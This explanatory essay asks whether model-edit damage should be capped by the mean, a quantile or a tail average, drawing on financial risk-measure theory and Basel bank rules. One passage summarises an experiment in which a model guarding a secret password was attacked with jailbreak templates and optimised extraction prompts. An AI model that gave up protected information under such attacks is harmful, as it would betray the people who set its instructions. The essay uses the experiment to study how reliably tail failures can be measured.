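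Cont and colleagues call an estimate robust if small changes in the loss distribution change it only slightly. They prove that a weighted average of quantiles is robust only if it gives no weight to the most extreme ones. Expected shortfall is therefore not robust, and neither is any other subadditive measure of this type. The mean is not robust either, although a single extreme value moves it only a hundredth as much as it moves the 99% tail average. *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, a set of slides by Wang, lists Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013) alongside Cont and colleagues as critics of expected shortfall on these grounds.

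The quantile is robust only if the distribution has no gap at the chosen level. If an edit causes 4 nats of damage on exactly 0.5% of all prompts and none on the rest, the 99.5% quantile of a sample of 1,000 prompts will be 0 about 62% of the time and 4 otherwise. An edit that badly damages one small group of prompts could easily create such a gap.

As a compromise, Cont and colleagues also propose averaging the quantiles over a range that stops short of the extreme, for example from 99% to 99.99%. This measure is robust by their definition, but that makes little practical difference in a sample of 1,000, where it gives almost the same result as the tail average and reacts almost as strongly to an outlier.

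Robustness is also less useful for testing edits than for measuring financial risk. An extreme loss in a bank's records may be a data error or the result of conditions that no longer exist. But a developer who finds 40 nats of damage on one prompt can run the prompt again. If the result is the same, the damage is real, and a measure that hardly changes because of it leaves out something important.

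However, some extreme or impossible values are measurement errors. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used software library, by comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two compressed copies of itself on 16,384 tokens of text. In half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits, the standard function underestimated the mean divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens, although KL divergence can't be negative. A second function returned infinity for more than 97% of the tokens.

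The errors arise because the divergence between two similar distributions is the small remainder after much larger terms cancel, so the rounding error can be larger than the divergence itself. They are therefore worst for small divergences. When Yang, Tang and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, the true mean divergences were below 0.0003 nats, and the standard function reported a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers. A strict mean cap, such as 0.0005 nats per token, is close to this range. Negative values also undermine the mean cap's guarantee about the tail.

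A single infinite value makes the mean and the tail average infinite, while the 99% quantile stays finite if fewer than 1% of the values are infinite. But no cap is usable when 97% of the values are infinite. Computing the divergence directly from the model's raw scores, before the model converts them into rounded probabilities, eliminated the infinite values in the experiment, so a developer doesn't need to choose a cap based on how it handles them.

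### Testing predictions of damage

A developer may want to predict the damage from an edit before running a full test, for example from the size of the weight update. To choose between prediction methods, the developer needs a score that favors accurate predictions. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only the true value gives the best expected score. Squared error is such a rule for the mean. For the 99% quantile, a suitable rule is a penalty of 0.99 points for each nat the prediction is too low and 0.01 points for each nat it is too high.

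*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows what can go wrong when forecasts are scored with an unsuitable rule. In a simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knows the process that generates the prices and predicts the true mean each day. Another always predicts 5, and the third always predicts 0.05. The informed forecaster scores best under squared error, but the one who always predicts 0.05 comes out slightly ahead under absolute error, which rewards predictions of the median.

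Gneiting also found that no scoring rule works for the tail average by itself. For example, an edit that causes 2 nats of damage on every prompt has the same 99% tail average as edit B, 2 nats, so a valid rule would have to give the prediction 2 the best expected score for both. If half of the prompts are then taken from each edit, the expected score for any prediction is the average of its two previous scores, so 2 still scores best. But in the combined set, 0.25% of prompts have 4 nats of damage and 50% have 2, so the tail average is 2.5 and the rule gives the best score to the wrong prediction.

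In 2016 Fissler and Ziegel published a solution, which is to score predictions of the quantile and the tail average together. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) includes a proof. For a predicted quantile v, a predicted tail average e above zero and an observed damage x, one suitable score is

ln e + ( v + max(x − v, 0) / (1 − α) ) / e

where lower is better. Whatever the value of e, the expected score is lowest when v is the true quantile. The expected value of the large bracket is then the true tail average T, which leaves ln e + T/e, and this is lowest when e equals T. Gneiting joined Fissler and Ziegel in exploring the consequences for testing risk models, in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015).

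*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) explains that elicitability matters for ranking prediction methods, but not for testing whether a single method is accurate. Acerbi and Székely proposed direct tests of expected shortfall in 2014. One approach adds up the damage on all prompts beyond the predicted quantile. With 1,000 prompts and a predicted 99% tail average of 2 nats, the sum should be about 20 nats. But the developer needs a model of the tail to decide how far from 20 is too far. A test of the quantile only has to count the prompts that exceed it, and the binomial distribution shows how much that count should vary.

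Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, consider expected shortfall a good measure despite these difficulties. They suggest testing it through four quantiles, such as 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75% for the 99% level. This makes the test as simple as counting, but it doesn't check anything beyond the highest of the four. Bank regulation also still uses both expected shortfall and quantiles. Wang, in *Robustness issues on risk measures*, lists both under Basel IV, the latest set of international bank rules.

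This dispute matters little when choosing a cap for finished edits, because the developer can measure the damage directly and has no predictions to rank.

### Whether the far tail can be measured

Developers would have less reason to cap only a quantile if they could extrapolate reliably from moderate damage to the worst cases. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a method for such extrapolation. It scores how close the model is to failing on each test prompt, then plots each of the highest scores, typically ten, against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast scores for much rarer prompts.

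Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* on real user prompts marked as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

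Extrapolation fails when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt whose scores follow a different pattern from the rest. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tested it with prompts that tried to extract it. Most of these prompts came from ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% ended in text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised prompts, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecasting method can work if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its worst failures more predictable, which cut the squared forecast error in this experiment by a factor of about 60.

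These results support the view that a small sample can't measure the far tail, but they don't show that the far tail is unimportant. For example, 0.39% of the ROME edits that Yang, Sun and colleagues made to GPT-J caused a collapse. These collapses wouldn't affect whether the edits met a 99% quantile cap, even if the developer had tested every edit and measured the damage perfectly. A sample of 299 edits would contain no collapse about 31% of the time. To rule out a collapse rate this high with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 770 edits without a collapse.

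The argument from poor measurement is also stronger for banks than for developers. A bank gets one new result per trading day, so 10,000 results take about 40 years. A developer can run 10,000 prompts through the original and the edited model, and add more if the estimate is too uncertain. With 29,956 clean prompts, the developer can cap the 99.99% quantile, which reduces the share of prompts the cap ignores from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It is harder to make sure that those prompts include the rare kinds that users will eventually send.

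## The case for capping the tail average

A tail-average cap limits the average damage in the worst cases. A quantile cap doesn't limit how severe those cases can be, and a mean cap averages them with all the others. Advocates of the tail average in finance rely on its coherence, which means that it satisfies a set of four axioms. The quantile doesn't satisfy all four. A related result is more useful for model edits. A 99% tail-average cap also limits the mean damage to the same level in every group that makes up at least 1% of the test prompts.

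*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) shows that a quantile can miss rare, large losses. Its example is a portfolio that, like an insurance seller's, nearly always earns a little and very occasionally loses a lot. If the insured event has a probability below 5%, the 95% value-at-risk is negative, as if the portfolio carried no risk. Similarly, edit B damages five prompts, but its 99% quantile is zero.

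### The four axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. The version below applies them to damage, so higher values are worse. X and Y are the damage values of two edits on the same prompts, ρ is the measure, a is any fixed number and h is any positive number.

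| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for edits |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y on every prompt, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | An edit that does at least as much damage on every prompt can't get a better score |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a | An extra 0.01 nats on every prompt raises the score by 0.01 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hX) = h · ρ(X) | Twice the damage on every prompt gives twice the score |
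| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | The score of the summed damage is at most the sum of the two scores |

The mean, the quantile and the tail average all satisfy the first three axioms. Translation invariance matters more to banks than to developers, because a bank can hold cash against a loss, and each extra euro of cash should lower its measured risk by one euro. For edits, the axiom only ensures that the score is in nats, so a developer can compare it with a limit in nats. Positive homogeneity ensures that switching from nats to bits doesn't change any ranking. It applies to scaling the damage values, not the strength of the edit. Doubling a small update to the weights roughly quadruples the divergence.

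Subadditivity is the axiom that the quantile violates. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the axiom's purpose with a bank that has several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the regulator should be able to conclude that the whole bank does too. The axiom's meaning is less clear for edits, because the divergences of two successive edits don't simply add up. But within one response, the divergence of the first half and the expected divergence of the second do add up. If the measure is subadditive, a developer who has limited the damage in each half also has a limit for the whole.

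### How the quantile violates subadditivity

Suppose edit D causes 3 nats of damage on each of eight of 1,000 prompts, and edit E causes the same damage on each of eight others. Neither edit affects the remaining prompts.

| Measure | D | E | D's score plus E's | Score of the summed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 99% tail average | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3 |

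Each edit damages 0.8% of the prompts, too few to affect the 99% quantile. Together they damage 1.6%, so the quantile rises to 3. The tail average is 2.4 for each edit (the mean of eight threes and two zeros) and 3 for the summed damage (the mean of ten threes).

The example follows one in Acerbi and Tasche's *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), where they interpret it as two risky bonds that never default together. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori use a more detailed pair. Each bond pays 70 with a probability of 3%, 90 with a probability of 2% and otherwise 100, and at most one pays less than 100. The 95% value-at-risk is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the two together. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each and 27.8 together. An investor who minimised value-at-risk would put all the money into one bond, although holding both spreads the risk.

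The tail average can't fail in this way. On the ten prompts with the most summed damage, D's damage alone averages at most 2.4 nats, because no ten prompts can have a higher average than D's ten worst. The same is true of E, so the summed damage averages at most 4.8 nats. This argument works for any two edits and any number of prompts in the tail.

Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, notes that a measure without subadditivity may reward a large firm for splitting itself in two. A developer could likewise split an edit to get it under a cap. An edit that damages 16 prompts by 3 nats fails any quantile cap below 3, but if the developer can split it into D and E, both parts pass even a cap of zero. Splitting also lowers the tail average, from 3 to 2.4 for each part, so the whole edit would fail a tail-average cap of 2.5 and both parts would pass. The developer can prevent this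 by dividing the limit between the parts. If each part has a tail average of at most 1.25, the tail average of their summed damage is at most 2.5. Dividing a quantile limit doesn't help, because two parts with a quantile of zero can still add up to a quantile of 3.

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out that value-at-risk, which is a quantile, is subadditive when profits and losses follow a normal distribution. If two edits damage the same prompts in the same order of severity, their quantiles add up exactly, as do their tail averages. Tasche shows that the quantile can also fail to be subadditive for two independent losses with a smooth distribution. In his example, the 99% value-at-risk is 98 for each loss and about 203 for the sum. But the chance of a loss above x falls only as 1/x there, so the mean loss is infinite, and neither a mean cap nor a tail-average cap would be of any use.

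Damage concentrated in a few edits is a more realistic cause of failure. Only 0.39% of the ROME edits made GPT-J collapse, too few to affect a 99% quantile over single edits. But if collapses occur independently, about 1.2% of sets of three edits contain at least one collapse, which is enough to affect a 99% quantile over such sets.

### Two definitions of the tail average

The phrase "average damage in the worst 1%" is ambiguous when several prompts have the same damage. One common definition, the conditional tail expectation, averages every value at or above the quantile. Expected shortfall, as Acerbi and Tasche define it, averages exactly the worst 1%, even if that means counting only some of the tied prompts.

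The two definitions differ greatly for edit D. Its 99% quantile is zero, and all 1,000 prompts have damage of at least zero, so the conditional tail expectation is the mean of the whole test set, 0.024 nats. The same is true for E. For the summed damage, the quantile is 3 and only the 16 damaged prompts reach it, so the conditional tail expectation is 3. This is more than 60 times the total of the two separate scores, which is nearly as bad a failure as the quantile's. Expected shortfall for D averages the ten worst prompts, eight with damage of 3 and two with zero, which gives 2.4.

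The general formula, with q for the 99% quantile and the sum running over the prompts with damage above q, is

T(α) = [ (1/n) · Σ dᵢ + q · ( 1 − α − share of prompts above q ) ] / (1 − α)

The second term adds just enough values equal to q to fill the tail. The formula also works when the tail is not a whole number of prompts. With 250 prompts, the worst 1% is two and a half prompts. If the three highest values are 4, 3 and 1 nats, the tail average is (4 + 3 + 0.5) / 2.5, or 3 nats. The conditional tail expectation would average all three values and give 2.67 nats.

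Averaging only the values strictly above the quantile causes a different problem because it violates monotonicity, so the developer could improve the score by doing more damage. D's score would be 3, but it would fall to 2.68 if the edit also did 0.1 nats of damage to one more prompt.

The conditional tail expectation is also sensitive to the chosen level. If the developer raises the level from 99.2% to 99.3%, D's score jumps from 0.024 to 3, while the expected shortfall is 3 at both levels. Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall changes continuously with the level for any distribution.

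If damage has a continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and the definitions agree, which is why many papers treat them as interchangeable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose caution about rare bad responses users can adjust. They define their tail measure as a conditional tail expectation, but then optimise a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that gives the expected shortfall. The two need not agree here, because the set of possible responses in the paper is finite. For damage, the formula is

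T(α) = minimum over t of { t + average of max(dᵢ − t, 0) / (1 − α) }

For edit D, the minimum is at t = 0, where the expression equals 0.024 / 0.01 = 2.4. A developer who uses this formula or averages the m largest values gets the coherent measure, but one who averages all values at or above the quantile may not. The difference matters because test results contain many ties, for instance when an edit has no effect on most prompts or when the damage score only records whether the answer changed.

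### The smallest coherent measure above the quantile

A developer might want a coherent measure that keeps the quantile's guarantee that 99% of prompts stay within the limit. To do so, the measure must never be lower than the quantile. Tasche reports that expected shortfall is the smallest such measure that is also law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on how often each damage value occurs and not on which prompts have it. Delbaen proved in 1998 that a smallest measure of this kind exists, and later work by Kusuoka and by Acerbi and Tasche identified it as expected shortfall. Without law invariance, there is no smallest coherent measure that is never lower than the quantile.

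An example shows why a coherent, law-invariant measure that is never below the 99% quantile can't be smaller than the tail average. Suppose a test set has 100,000 prompts and an edit damages 800 of them by 3 nats, the same proportion as edit D. Let r be the edit's score under such a measure. Choose a group of 1,001 prompts that includes the 800. By law invariance, the score stays at r if the damage moves to any other 800 prompts in the group. Now take 1,001 versions of the edit, rotating the damage through the group so that each prompt is damaged in exactly 800 versions. Summed over the versions, the damage is 2,400 nats on each of the 1,001 prompts. These prompts make up just over 1% of the test set, so the 99% quantile of the summed damage is 2,400, and the score of the summed damage is at least that high. By subadditivity, that score is also at most 1,001 · r. So r is at least 2,400 /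 1,001, or 2.398 nats, and this lower bound approaches the tail average of 2.4 for larger test sets with the same proportion of damaged prompts.

So for a given limit, a tail-average cap rejects fewer edits than any other coherent, law-invariant cap that also keeps the quantile within the limit. It still rejects far more than a quantile cap, since edit D passes a quantile cap at any level up to 99.2%. The result matters only to developers who want to limit the quantile. The mean is also coherent and law-invariant, but it can be well below the quantile, as with edit C.

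### A mean cap for every group

The strongest reason to cap the tail average of an edit's damage comes from another way of writing it. Let the developer give each test prompt a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. An ordinary mean gives every prompt the weight 1/n. The tail average is the highest weighted mean that the developer can produce without giving any prompt more than 1/(1 − α) times its ordinary weight:

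T(α) = maximum of Σ wᵢ · dᵢ, where 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 / ((1 − α)n) and Σ wᵢ = 1

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) states this result, known as the dual form, for general distributions. It is easy to check on a finite test set. At the 99% level with 1,000 prompts, no weight can exceed 0.1, so the weighted mean is highest when the ten worst prompts each get a weight of 0.1 and the rest get zero, which makes it the average of the ten worst.

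One such reweighting spreads all the weight equally over a group that makes up at least 1% of the prompts, so the average damage in that group can't exceed the 99% tail average. This holds for every group of at least that size, whether it consists of medical questions, prompts in Portuguese or requests from people who write in short fragments, and the developer doesn't need to identify the groups in advance. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. They measure damage as the absolute change in expected reward on tasks that the agent used to complete. A tail-average cap of δ then limits the average change to δ in every group at least as large as the tail, whereas a mean cap of δ allows up to δ/w in a group with a share w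 of the tasks.

The difference is large for small groups. Under a mean cap of 0.02 nats, a group with 1% of the prompts could have an average damage of 2 nats. If the original model practically never gave harmful responses to this group, the edited model could give them up to 86% of the time. Under a 99% tail-average cap of 0.02 nats, it could give them at most 2% of the time, and the same bound holds for every other group at least as large. A mean cap would have to be 100 times as strict to guarantee this, and would then reject many harmless edits. A quantile cap can't guarantee it however low the limit, because the whole group could lie beyond the quantile.

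The protection weakens gradually for groups that make up less than 1% of prompts. The total damage in such a group can't exceed the total damage in the worst 1% of prompts, so a group with 0.1% of the prompts can have average damage of up to ten times the tail average. The guarantee also requires a larger test set. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the tail average of a bounded score takes one over the tail size times as many samples as estimating the mean, or about 100 times as many at the 99% level.

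The dual form also covers changes in what users ask. A test set rarely has the same mix of prompts as actual use, and the mix varies from one customer to another. If no kind of prompt is more than 100 times as common in use as in the test set, the average damage in use is at most the 99% tail average. Suppose edit B's five damaged prompts are questions about drug doses, which make up 0.5% of the test set. For a general assistant whose prompts have the same mix as the test set, the average damage is 0.02 nats. In a hospital where half of all prompts are questions of these five kinds, it is 2 nats, which equals B's tail average. If they make up 60% of the prompts, they are 120 times as common as in the test set, so the bound no longer applies, and the average damage rises to 2.4 nats.

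Reweighting can't cover prompts that the test set lacks, because their weight is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 100. A test set without any Portuguese gives no protection to people who write in Portuguese, whichever measure the developer caps. Likewise, a test set without rare attacks, such as the optimised prompts in the password experiment, gives no protection against them.

The guarantee may also be stricter than a developer needs, because it protects every possible set of prompts above the minimum size, including sets with nothing in common. The ten worst prompts in a test might be about ten different subjects, and no real group of users would send only those. If the developer knows which groups matter, a less strict version is possible. *Fisher-Glass Learning* gives the dual form for a fixed list of groups, in which the weights can shift between groups but not within them:

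T(α) = maximum of Σ w(g) · Z(g), where 0 ≤ w(g) ≤ π(g) / (1 − α) and Σ w(g) = 1

Here Z(g) is the average damage in group g and π(g) is the group's share of the prompts. Suppose a test set of 1,000 prompts covers 20 topics with 50 prompts each, and the level is 95%. The maximum is then the average damage in the worst topic. If B's five damaged prompts belong to five different topics, that average is 0.08 nats, while the 95% tail average over single prompts is 0.4. If all five belong to one topic, both figures are 0.4. The grouped version distinguishes scattered damage from damage concentrated in one topic, but it no longer protects groups the developer didn't think of.

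### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is an argument against the quantile but not against the mean. The mean and the maximum both satisfy all four axioms, and for the mean, subadditivity is an exact equality. Any fixed weighted average of coherent measures is also coherent, so a developer could cap half the mean plus half the tail average.

Tasche describes a family of coherent measures that includes the mean and the tail average. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles, with weights that never decrease as the quantile level rises. Equal weights at all levels give the mean, and equal weights above 99% with zero weight below give the 99% tail average. The compromise that Cont and colleagues proposed, an average of the quantiles from 99% to 99.99%, doesn't belong to the family because its weight drops to zero above 99.99%.

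*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proves that measuring a model by its performance on the worst group, with one or several minimum group sizes, gives a coherent, law-invariant measure, and that coherent, law-invariant measures can be written this way. Choosing among these measures therefore means choosing which group sizes to protect. The mean protects only the whole population, the 99% tail average protects every group that makes up at least 1% of it, and the maximum protects every prompt.

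How small a group deserves protection depends on who will use the model and how much their mix of prompts might differ from the test set's. The axioms don't determine this. If the test prompts are a fair sample of actual use and every harmful answer counts the same, capping the mean is enough. If the model will serve hospitals, schools and law firms with very different mixes of prompts, the mean over one combined test set may not describe any of them.

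### Objections to the axioms

Acerbi and Tasche treat the axioms as the definition of risk. In their 2001 paper, they call speaking of non-coherent risk measures "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature", and compare value-at-risk to a barometer used to decide what to wear. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, say more mildly that the axioms helped clarify how to measure the risk of a financial position. The milder view suits model edits better, because the axioms were proposed for money and each one needs its own justification when applied to damage to a model.

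Positive homogeneity is the easiest axiom to question. A position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky if the bank can't sell it quickly. Föllmer and Schied therefore proposed a weaker set of axioms in 2002, which replaces homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity, meaning that the score of a blend of two positions must not exceed the same blend of their scores. For edits, by contrast, a rise from 4 nats to 8 doubles the score but can do little further harm, because a token that used to be certain has almost no probability left at 4 nats. A developer can avoid this problem by capping the tail average of a bounded measure such as total variation distance. The quantile fails even the weaker axioms, because it isn't convex. An equal blend of the damage from D and E is 1.5 nats on 16 prompts, so its 99% quantile is 1.5, while the same blend of their quantiles is zero.

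Subadditivity also has critics. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that a subadditive capital rule can leave a merged firm more exposed than the two firms were before. Suppose two independent banks each have a 1% chance of losing 10 million euros and hold capital equal to their 99% tail average, which is 10 million each. Each can always cover its loss. If they merge, the chance of a double loss is 0.01%, so the tail average of the combined loss, and hence the capital held, is 10.1 million. If both losses occur, the merged bank is 9.9 million short. The paper proposes an additional "regulator's condition" to address this, and finds that value-at-risk at a suitable level satisfies it at the lowest cost.

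This objection is about how much money a firm should hold in reserve. A developer who caps edits holds no reserve against the damage from D and E, so combining them doesn't release any money. The developer only needs to know how high the tail average of the combined damage can get, and subadditivity gives a correct upper limit. The bank example illustrates this, as the merged bank's 10.1 million is well within the 20 million that subadditivity allows.

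Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, adds that the effect of a bank merger depends on whose losses one counts. The creditors as a whole benefit, but some of them may be worse off, and the deposit insurance scheme may have to pay out more. A similar concern applies to edits, because a law-invariant measure scores damage to drug questions the same as damage to trivia questions. A developer who considers the drug questions ten times as important can count each of them ten times in the test set. The tail average of the enlarged set still satisfies all four axioms. It protects smaller groups of drug questions than before, but it protects everything else less.

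## Why bank regulators moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall

In 2016, bank regulators replaced value-at-risk, which is a quantile, with expected shortfall, which is a tail average. They said they did so because value-at-risk ignores the size of the losses beyond it. They also began to base the measure on data from a crisis, which may matter more than the change of measure. Their decision supports the argument that a quantile can hide severe damage, but it offers little evidence that a tail average works better in practice.

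### The quantile before and after the financial crisis

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international forum of bank supervisors, agrees minimum standards that each jurisdiction then writes into its own law. Its first accord, in 1988, set rules for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A 1996 amendment extended these rules to the trading book, the positions a bank holds to trade. Banks could choose between a standard formula and their own models, according to *In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall. A bank with its own model calculated the 99% value-at-risk of its losses over ten days.

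This capital proved too low in the crisis that began in 2007. The Financial Stability Institute's summary *Revised market risk framework* (2017) calls the trading books of that time "materially undercapitalised". The quantile was only one cause. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) also cites models that relied on recent, calm data and assumed that banks could sell or hedge any position within ten days. Some structured credit products had hardly changed in price before the crisis, so a quantile and a tail average computed from their price history would both have been low.

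In July 2009 the Basel Committee introduced a stop-gap known as Basel 2.5. Banks now had to hold capital against both ordinary value-at-risk and stressed value-at-risk, which is the same quantile calculated from a period of severe market stress. According to the Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), the package raised capital requirements substantially, particularly for securitisations (bundles of loans that banks sell as securities).

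The Basel Committee then reviewed the whole framework, and in May 2012 its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed expected shortfall as a measure that "better captures 'tail risk'". In October 2013 the Committee chose a 97.5% level and a single calculation based on stress data, since holding capital against both current and stressed value-at-risk might be "unnecessarily duplicative". When it announced the final standard in January 2016, the Committee again gave the "prudent capture of 'tail risk'" as the reason for using expected shortfall (Basel Committee, 2016). *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) revised other parts of the standard but kept expected shortfall.

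### How far the Committee relied on coherence

The Committee knew that value-at-risk can violate subadditivity, and in 2010 a working group reviewed the research for the Committee. In *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, Duellmann, Aramonte and colleagues (2011) warned that the value-at-risk figures of separate trading desks may add up to less than the risk of the whole bank, which they considered a practical problem. *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* also notes that combining portfolios occasionally increases total value-at-risk in practice.

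But the working group didn't speak for the Basel Committee. When the Committee explained its choice in 2013, it mentioned tail risk and some practical benefits, but not coherence or subadditivity. Its official glossary even defines expected shortfall as "the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR". Taken literally, this is the version that violates monotonicity when losses tie.

Subadditivity is still useful in the final formula. The Committee distrusts the diversification benefits in banks' models, because losses that are usually unrelated can occur together in a crisis. A bank therefore calculates expected shortfall for all risks together and for each of five classes separately: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The requirement is the average of the joint figure and the sum of the five. If the joint figure is 60 million euros and the five add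 up to 100 million, the requirement is 80 million.

If the losses from the five classes add up to the total loss, this average is never below the joint figure, because expected shortfall is subadditive. With value-at-risk, which is not subadditive, the average can be lower. For example, the two bonds described by Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori have a value-at-risk of 8.9 each and 27.8 together. Averaging 27.8 with the sum of 17.8 would reduce the requirement to 22.8.

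### Why 97.5% replaced 99%

The Committee lowered the level because it wanted the new measure to capture a "broadly similar" amount of risk to the old one. For a normal distribution, the 99% value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The two differ noticeably only if the tail is heavier:

| Shape of the loss distribution | 97.5% expected shortfall compared with 99% value-at-risk |
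|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% higher |
| Share of losses above x falls as 1/x³ | 11% higher |
| Share of losses above x falls as 1/x² | 26% higher |

The new measure can also be lower than the old one. The edits A, B and C from the first example show when this happens:

| Edit | 99% quantile | 97.5% tail average |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.02 nats on every prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: 4 nats on 5 of 1,000 prompts | 0 | 0.8 |
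| C: 0.5 nats on 20 prompts, 0.01 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Under a limit of 0.45 nats, B would pass and C would fail with value-at-risk, and the reverse would happen with expected shortfall. The change therefore affects which risks pass, even where it hardly affects overall strictness. The lower level also protects small groups less. If the 97.5% tail average meets its limit, a group with 1% of the prompts can still have average damage of up to 2.5 times that limit.

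The Committee expected further benefits, including more stable results and "often less sensitivity to extreme outlier observations". The claim about outliers is hard to reconcile with the robustness results of Cont and colleagues. With 250 daily losses, 97.5% expected shortfall averages the worst 6.25 days. If the largest loss rises by 10 million euros, expected shortfall rises by 1.6 million, but the 99% value-at-risk, which is the third-largest loss, stays the same.

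### Stress periods and liquidity horizons

The choice of data can change the result much more than the choice of measure. Under the chapter on capital in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank has to find the 12 months, going back at least to 2007, in which its present portfolio would have lost the most. Because many prices lack such a long history, the bank searches with a reduced set of risk factors (the prices and rates that its model tracks) and scales up the result:

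ES = ES(reduced set, stress) × ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now)

If the ratio is below 1, it counts as 1. Suppose the reduced set gives an expected shortfall of 30 million euros under stress and 10 million now, and the full set gives 12 million now. The ratio is then 12 / 10 = 1.2, and the final expected shortfall is 30 × 1.2 = 36 million euros.

The Committee also abandoned the assumption that a bank can leave any position within ten days. Each type of risk now has a liquidity horizon, which is the time a bank would need to sell or hedge the position in a stressed market. The horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 40 days for the credit spreads of investment-grade companies and 120 days for the volatility of credit spreads. The bank calculates a ten-day expected shortfall E₁ for all risks, E₂ for those with a horizon of at least 20 days, and so on, and combines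 them:

ES = √( E₁² + Σ Eⱼ² · (Lⱼ − Lⱼ₋₁) / 10 )

Here the sum runs from j = 2 to 5, and the horizons L₁ to L₅ are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 days. For a portfolio exposed only to the credit spreads of investment-grade companies, with a ten-day expected shortfall of 10 million euros, the formula gives √(100 + 100 + 200), or 20 million. The longer horizon doubles the expected shortfall, whereas switching from value-at-risk to expected shortfall would add 26% even with the heaviest tail in the table.

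Banks still use value-at-risk, rather than expected shortfall, to measure the risk that a company defaults. They calculate it at 99.9% over one year, although a quantile is weakest for rare, large losses. The problem is smaller for a bank with positions in many companies.

### Models still have to pass a test of value-at-risk

Banks also continue to check their models against value-at-risk, which is easier to test than expected shortfall. The chapter on backtesting in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare its daily results over the past 250 trading days with the 99% one-day value-at-risk that its model predicted. It counts a breach whenever the loss was larger. It repeats the count with the loss that the previous evening's positions would have made without further trading, and uses the higher count. The number of breaches determines a multiplier for the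 capital requirement:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. An individual trading desk must switch to the standardised approach, which uses fixed formulas, if it has more than 12 breaches at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. An accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6 breaches, respectively. Each desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which compares the risk model's daily results with those from the desk's own pricing. A desk fails if the rank correlation between the two sets of results is below 0.7 or if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds 0.12.

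Duellmann and colleagues point out that counting breaches has little power to detect a bad model when breaches are few. If breaches on different days are independent, an accurate model stays in the green zone 89% of the time, but a model with twice the expected rate of breaches still stays there 44% of the time. The count also ignores severity, so four enormous losses look better than five that barely exceed the prediction. Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, reports the objection that this test leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the change.

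### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2016 standard was due to take effect in January 2019. The Committee postponed it to 2022 and then, during the pandemic, to 2023. Several large jurisdictions have taken longer.

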